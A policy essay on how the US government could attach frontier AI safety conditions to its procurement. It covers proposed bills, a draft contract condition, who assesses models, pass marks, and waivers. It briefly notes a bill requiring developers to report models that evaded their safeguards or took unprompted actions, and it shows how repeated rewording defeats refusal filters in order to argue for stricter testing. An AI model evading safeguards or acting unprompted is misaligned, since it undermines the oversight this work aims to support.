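The Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, is considering what the government should do next. Its charter, adopted on October 15, gives it until mid-February 2027. Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the task force commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models. Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, will build a system for developers to report breaches, jailbreaks and other problems.

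The task force's leaders warned companies that "delayed notification" would not be tolerated (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that reported late. A contract term could set a penalty.

### Proposals to build on

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI itself recommends that agencies ban frontier systems from government computers unless they have undergone a recognised safety evaluation, and stop buying products that rely on unevaluated models for sensitive work. OpenAI wants CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release, but without the power to block them.

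As worded, OpenAI's restriction requires only that a model has been evaluated, so a model that did terribly would still qualify. The proposal also suits OpenAI, which already gives government testers access to its models. Even so, it helps to have a leading developer on record as accepting the principle.

Schoemaker based a more general plan on the history of cybersecurity purchasing. The government would sort AI systems into risk categories and require audits only where the risk justified them. Outside auditors would do most of the auditing, but officials would make the final decision. Contracts would require suppliers to report incidents. Schoemaker also recommended training purchasing staff.

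The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. The paper would give the assessments to federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres' agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI companies for money. NIST would publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

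In Congress, the closest proposal to a frontier safety condition is a bill from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat. It would cover companies with Defense Department AI deals worth $100 million or more. According to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, they would have to disclose:

- their security practices and who has access to their model weights;
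- any theft, sabotage or unauthorised access, with national security incidents reported within 72 hours;
- cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or took unprompted actions, with material problems reported within seven days.

Each company would have to certify at least every 90 days that its information was still accurate and complete. These conditions govern a developer's conduct, and a false certificate would be much easier to prove than a broken promise to be careful. But the bill's main purpose is to protect the department. Its $100 million threshold could also cause trouble, because the Pentagon's 2025 agreements would exceed it if officials counted their ceilings, but not if they counted only the money committed.

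The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would regulate developers directly. All frontier developers would have to publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents, according to Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act is Congress's best*. Larger developers would have further duties, and the bill would require independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If it passed, a purchasing condition could be as short as a ban on agencies buying from developers that had broken the law.

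### A model condition

Until then, a condition has to set out its own requirements. The draft below is for a government-wide contract such as the GSA Schedule. It combines parts of the proposals above, and its numbers are illustrative.

1. The condition applies when an agency buys a frontier model directly, through a reseller or inside another product. It covers developers that spent at least $100 million on computing for frontier training in the past year.
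2. The developer must give CAISI its safety framework, the results of CAISI's listed tests on the version it will deliver, and an independent assessment of how it protects that model's weights. It must explain any differences between the safeguards on the government version and the public one. It may redact what it publishes, but not CAISI's copy.
3. The developer must update this file before delivering a major new version. It must report serious incidents within 72 hours if they involve the delivered model or another model with the same weights or safeguards.
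4. An assessor approved by the government reviews the file, and CAISI decides within 30 days. If CAISI is late, agencies may use the model for 90 days while it finishes.
5. Every agency may order an accepted model without repeating the review. Agencies comparing bids give extra credit for results above the minimum.
6. A developer that falls short has 30 days to fix the problem. After that, agencies stop placing new orders. If the problem remains, they replace the model within six months.
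7. CAISI must give written reasons and let the developer respond before a penalty takes effect. The developer can appeal to a panel that had no part in the decision and must rule within 30 days.
8. An agency head may waive the condition for a named use for up to 180 days, and must report the waiver to Congress.

### Evidence that developers already produce

A developer shouldn't have to write a second safety framework for federal buyers. OpenAI says California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share common requirements for frontier developers. Illinois legislators added third-party audits to the California and New York approach, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. The documents that developers prepare for the states could make up much of what they submit to federal buyers.

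| Evidence | What already exists | What the model condition adds |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Frameworks published under state law or voluntarily | An unredacted copy for CAISI |
| Test results | Developers' own reports and the government's voluntary tests | The same listed tests for every developer, on the version delivered |
| Protection of weights | Developers' descriptions of their security | An independent assessment |
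| Incident reports | Reports under state law, and GSA's seven-day notice of weaker safeguards | Notice within 72 hours, including incidents in public models that share weights or safeguards |

The contract should copy out the requirements it needs from state law, because a clause that merely told developers to comply with SB 53 could have no effect if Congress overrode that law. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft bill preceding the FRONTIER Act could override all three states' frontier laws. Officials may also be reluctant to enforce a state law through federal contracts. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that Trump told agencies in December 2025 to challenge state AI regulation.

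The condition would require the developer to explain differences between the government and public versions because an attacker would probably use the public one. An agency can legitimately ask how the product it is buying differs from the standard product. If the developer has to write that its public chatbot lacks a biology filter that the government version has, someone at the company will have to explain why. This duty is on safer legal ground because the agency isn't telling the company how to run its public service.

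### Who checks the file?

Like the plan from the Federation of American Scientists, the draft puts an independent assessor between the developer and the officials who decide. CAISI would still write the tests and make the decision, but research centres could run the tests, which would give someone outside CAISI a chance to catch its mistakes. The centres the federation names would be independent of the developer, but they do much of their work for defense agencies, and the Pentagon wants new models within 30 days of release, so they would not be independent of a customer that wants the models quickly. Their relevant experience is mainly in AI and cybersecurity, so biology tests would need other specialists, perhaps from the Energy Department's laboratories.

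The government could use private auditors instead. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the draft Great American AI Act would have had CAISI certify independent organisations to audit developers. The developers would have hired the auditors, who might then worry about losing a client if they were too strict.

Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of OpenAI's plan for the Institute for Security and Technology, suggests that the government could do the work itself, faster and more independently, since there are only about five frontier labs. If each lab released six major versions a year, assessors would have 30 files to review annually. A team that spent four weeks on each could finish about 12 a year, so three teams would be enough. Even at $1 million each, the reviews would cost $30 million a year, about 1% of what agencies commit to AI contracts annually, according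 to Denford and colleagues. The government could therefore pay for the reviews instead of charging developers.

### What should count as a pass?

Khan argues that there are no agreed methods for measuring loss of control (humans losing the ability to direct an AI system) or how much AI is speeding up its own development. She thinks the methods for biological, chemical and cyber risks are unsettled too. So the first version of the condition should require complete and accurate results for every listed test, but set pass marks only where independent assessors reach similar conclusions.

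A pass mark needs careful design. Suppose a model must refuse 98% of dangerous biology questions. That sounds strict, but a user can reword a question and try again. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would be:

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

A model could therefore pass and still give a persistent user a 64% chance of an answer. Real attempts are not independent, because a filter that recognises the subject may block every version of a question, while a skilled user learns from each refusal. So assessors should let testers make many attempts at each question and count it as a failure if any attempt works. They should also check whether the answers are useful, because a model too weak to help anyone make a pathogen doesn't need a strict filter.

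CAISI could publish a test's subjects, number of attempts and pass mark, but keep the questions secret. That would be fairer than the NSA's classified benchmark. Ropes & Gray point out that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the NSA's threshold.

### What does a developer gain by passing?

The draft makes acceptance a condition of entry because developers can ignore a few points in a bid if they expect to win anyway. It also adds credit for better results, to give companies a reason to exceed the minimum. Neither reward would make up for a long delay, because federal contracts contribute so little to a leading developer's revenue. Speed may be worth more to developers, and the government can offer it at little cost.

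For example, a developer planning a public release on March 1 could give the government access at the end of January. The assessor could do its review during the voluntary 30-day window, and agencies could order the model on launch day. A rival that released a similar model on March 1 without a file would wait until about the end of March for a decision. It would lose a month of federal orders and might miss the Pentagon's 30-day delivery target.

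A pass could also become useful outside government. Ropes & Gray expects voluntary federal testing to become a standard that companies feel pressure to follow, and cites California's certification of AI vendors as an example of how such standards spread. A hospital choosing between two chatbots can ask whether CAISI accepted each one, since it cannot run its own virology tests.

### What does failure cost?

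Stopping new orders is a good first penalty because agencies can bear it. Staff who already use the model can keep working, while the developer can't expand its sales to agencies and has to explain to other customers why it isn't on the government's list. If agencies had to remove the model immediately, they would probably look for reasons not to enforce the condition. Stopping new orders also works against a developer that charges almost nothing, since withholding payment would have little effect.

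The six months allowed for replacement is the same period Trump gave the Pentagon to stop using Claude. If a serious incident makes even a few more days of use too dangerous, an agency can already suspend the model under GSA's clause while the developer responds.

Appeals should be quick because rivals keep selling while a developer waits. Anthropic waited up to three months for the Pentagon to reconsider its exclusion, long enough for a rival to release a new model. The appeal panel should include people who can judge technical disputes, such as whether an assessor marked a harmless answer as dangerous. A developer that loses should still be able to go to court.

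### Will companies just produce better paperwork?

Khan objects that OpenAI's plan would let a developer write its own framework and report, then decide what to redact to protect security or trade secrets. Khan adds that the annual auditor would check whether the company had followed its own framework, so a company with a weak one could pass easily.

The draft addresses some of this by having CAISI choose the tests and see the whole file, and by letting agencies run their own tests on the delivered model. False test results would also expose a company to liability under the False Claims Act. But developers would learn what the tests cover and concentrate on those dangers, and a model could pass every test while posing a risk that nobody knows how to test for. CAISI should state in each decision which major risks it did not assess, so that buyers don't treat acceptance as proof that a model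 is safe.

### Small companies and open models

Smaller labs told Nolan that they feared the White House's private framework would push customers towards "government-approved" closed models. A formal list of accepted models would make that more likely. A start-up below the spending threshold would not have to file anything, but a cautious official might still choose an accepted model over the start-up's. GSA could reduce this risk by letting smaller developers apply voluntarily and by paying for their reviews. According to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, the bill's sponsors also tie coverage to spending on research and development so that smaller companies avoid the paperwork.

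A safety condition is harder to write for open-weight models. Users can remove the safeguards, so it is better to test whether the model is dangerous without them. There is no point in assessing how well a developer protects weights it has already published. If tests show that the model gives little help with severe harm, it should pass as easily as a closed model. The condition would exclude a model that gives a lot of help, because the developer cannot fix that with a filter on the government's copy.

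Open-model companies would call this unfair, because a closed model with the same abilities could pass by having a good filter. The greater risk from open models justifies the difference, although closed models' filters also fail. If a platform company wants to offer a foreign open model, the publisher may refuse to send CAISI anything. The platform could test the model and submit the results, but it couldn't describe how the publisher had developed it. An exception that accepted the platform's tests alone would keep more models available, but it would require less information about models from uncooperative publishers.

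### What if the best model fails?

An agency defending a power grid may need the strongest cybersecurity model available, even if its developer hasn't finished the required paperwork. Agencies wanted Anthropic's Mythos despite the dispute with the company. Officials would surely want an exception in a similar case, and sometimes they would be right to want one.

The waiver in the draft is narrow so that developers still have an incentive to meet the condition. If the Energy Department waived the condition for a team of 40 cyber defenders, the developer still couldn't sell the model to the department's thousands of office workers, so it would have a reason to complete the file. To renew the waiver after 180 days, the agency head should have to show that no accepted model could do the work. A determined department could still renew it every time, but Congress would know about the renewals.

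### Could an administration redefine "safety"?

A future president could keep the purchasing condition but change what it rewards. Federal procurement is already used for other purposes. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that a senior Pentagon purchasing official issued guidance in October 2026 to support Trump's "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" directives. If contracts required only a "safe" model, an official could treat an unwelcome political opinion as a safety failure.

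The wording of the condition can make this harder. It should list the dangers it covers, such as help with biological, chemical and cyber attacks, and require public comment before CAISI adds another. It should also forbid assessors from considering a model's political views, the developer's public statements or the limits the developer sets on customers' use. The Pentagon could still refuse to buy from a company that rejected "any lawful use" terms, but it could not record that decision as a failed safety assessment.

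Critics of government control may object that any such list gives officials too much power, but officials have considerable power without one. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Nolan that the voluntary framework was already a "de facto licensing regime". The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. A company in that position could compare its treatment with published criteria, but it can't easily show that a classified test was applied unfairly.

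An administration could still repeal the condition and write a different one. How hard that would be depends on where the condition appears.

### Statute, regulation, memorandum or contract?

| Route | Likely speed | Reach | How a later administration could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act of Congress | A year or more, plus time to write detailed rules | Every agency, including the Pentagon's other transaction agreements if Congress says so | It would need Congress to repeal it, but could enforce it slowly |
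| Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) | Weeks through class deviations, much longer for a final rule | Ordinary contracts across the government, but few other transaction agreements | New deviations, followed by a new rule |
| OMB memorandum | Months | Agencies' AI purchases outside national security systems | A new memorandum |
| One agency's contracts | Immediate for a single solicitation, about seven months for GSA's AI clause | That agency's purchases, or orders from GSA's catalogue | The agency removes the term |

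An OMB memorandum is probably the weakest of these. It depends on each agency to write suitable contract terms, and the 2024 red-teaming requirement lasted only six months. A FAR clause would give every agency the same wording, but without an act of Congress or an executive order behind it, vendors could object that it does not belong in commercial contracts.

GSA could start sooner than anyone else by issuing a safety condition as a class deviation, as it did with its AI clause. Many agencies buy from its catalogue. GSA could begin with the least controversial parts: the framework, the listed tests on the delivered model and the incident reports. A frontier developer might decline to join, but it would then have to negotiate with agencies one at a time.

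Only Congress could make the condition last and apply it reliably to the Pentagon, which is by far the largest potential buyer. It could attach the condition to the annual defense bill or combine it with the Banks–Gillibrand reports. Congress should set a deadline, which it failed to do when it told the Pentagon to protect model weights.

Khan warns against enacting obligations before the tests and assessors exist, and a GSA trial would help avoid this. After a year, Congress would know how many developers had filed, how often agencies had asked for waivers and whether assessors could finish a review in 30 days.
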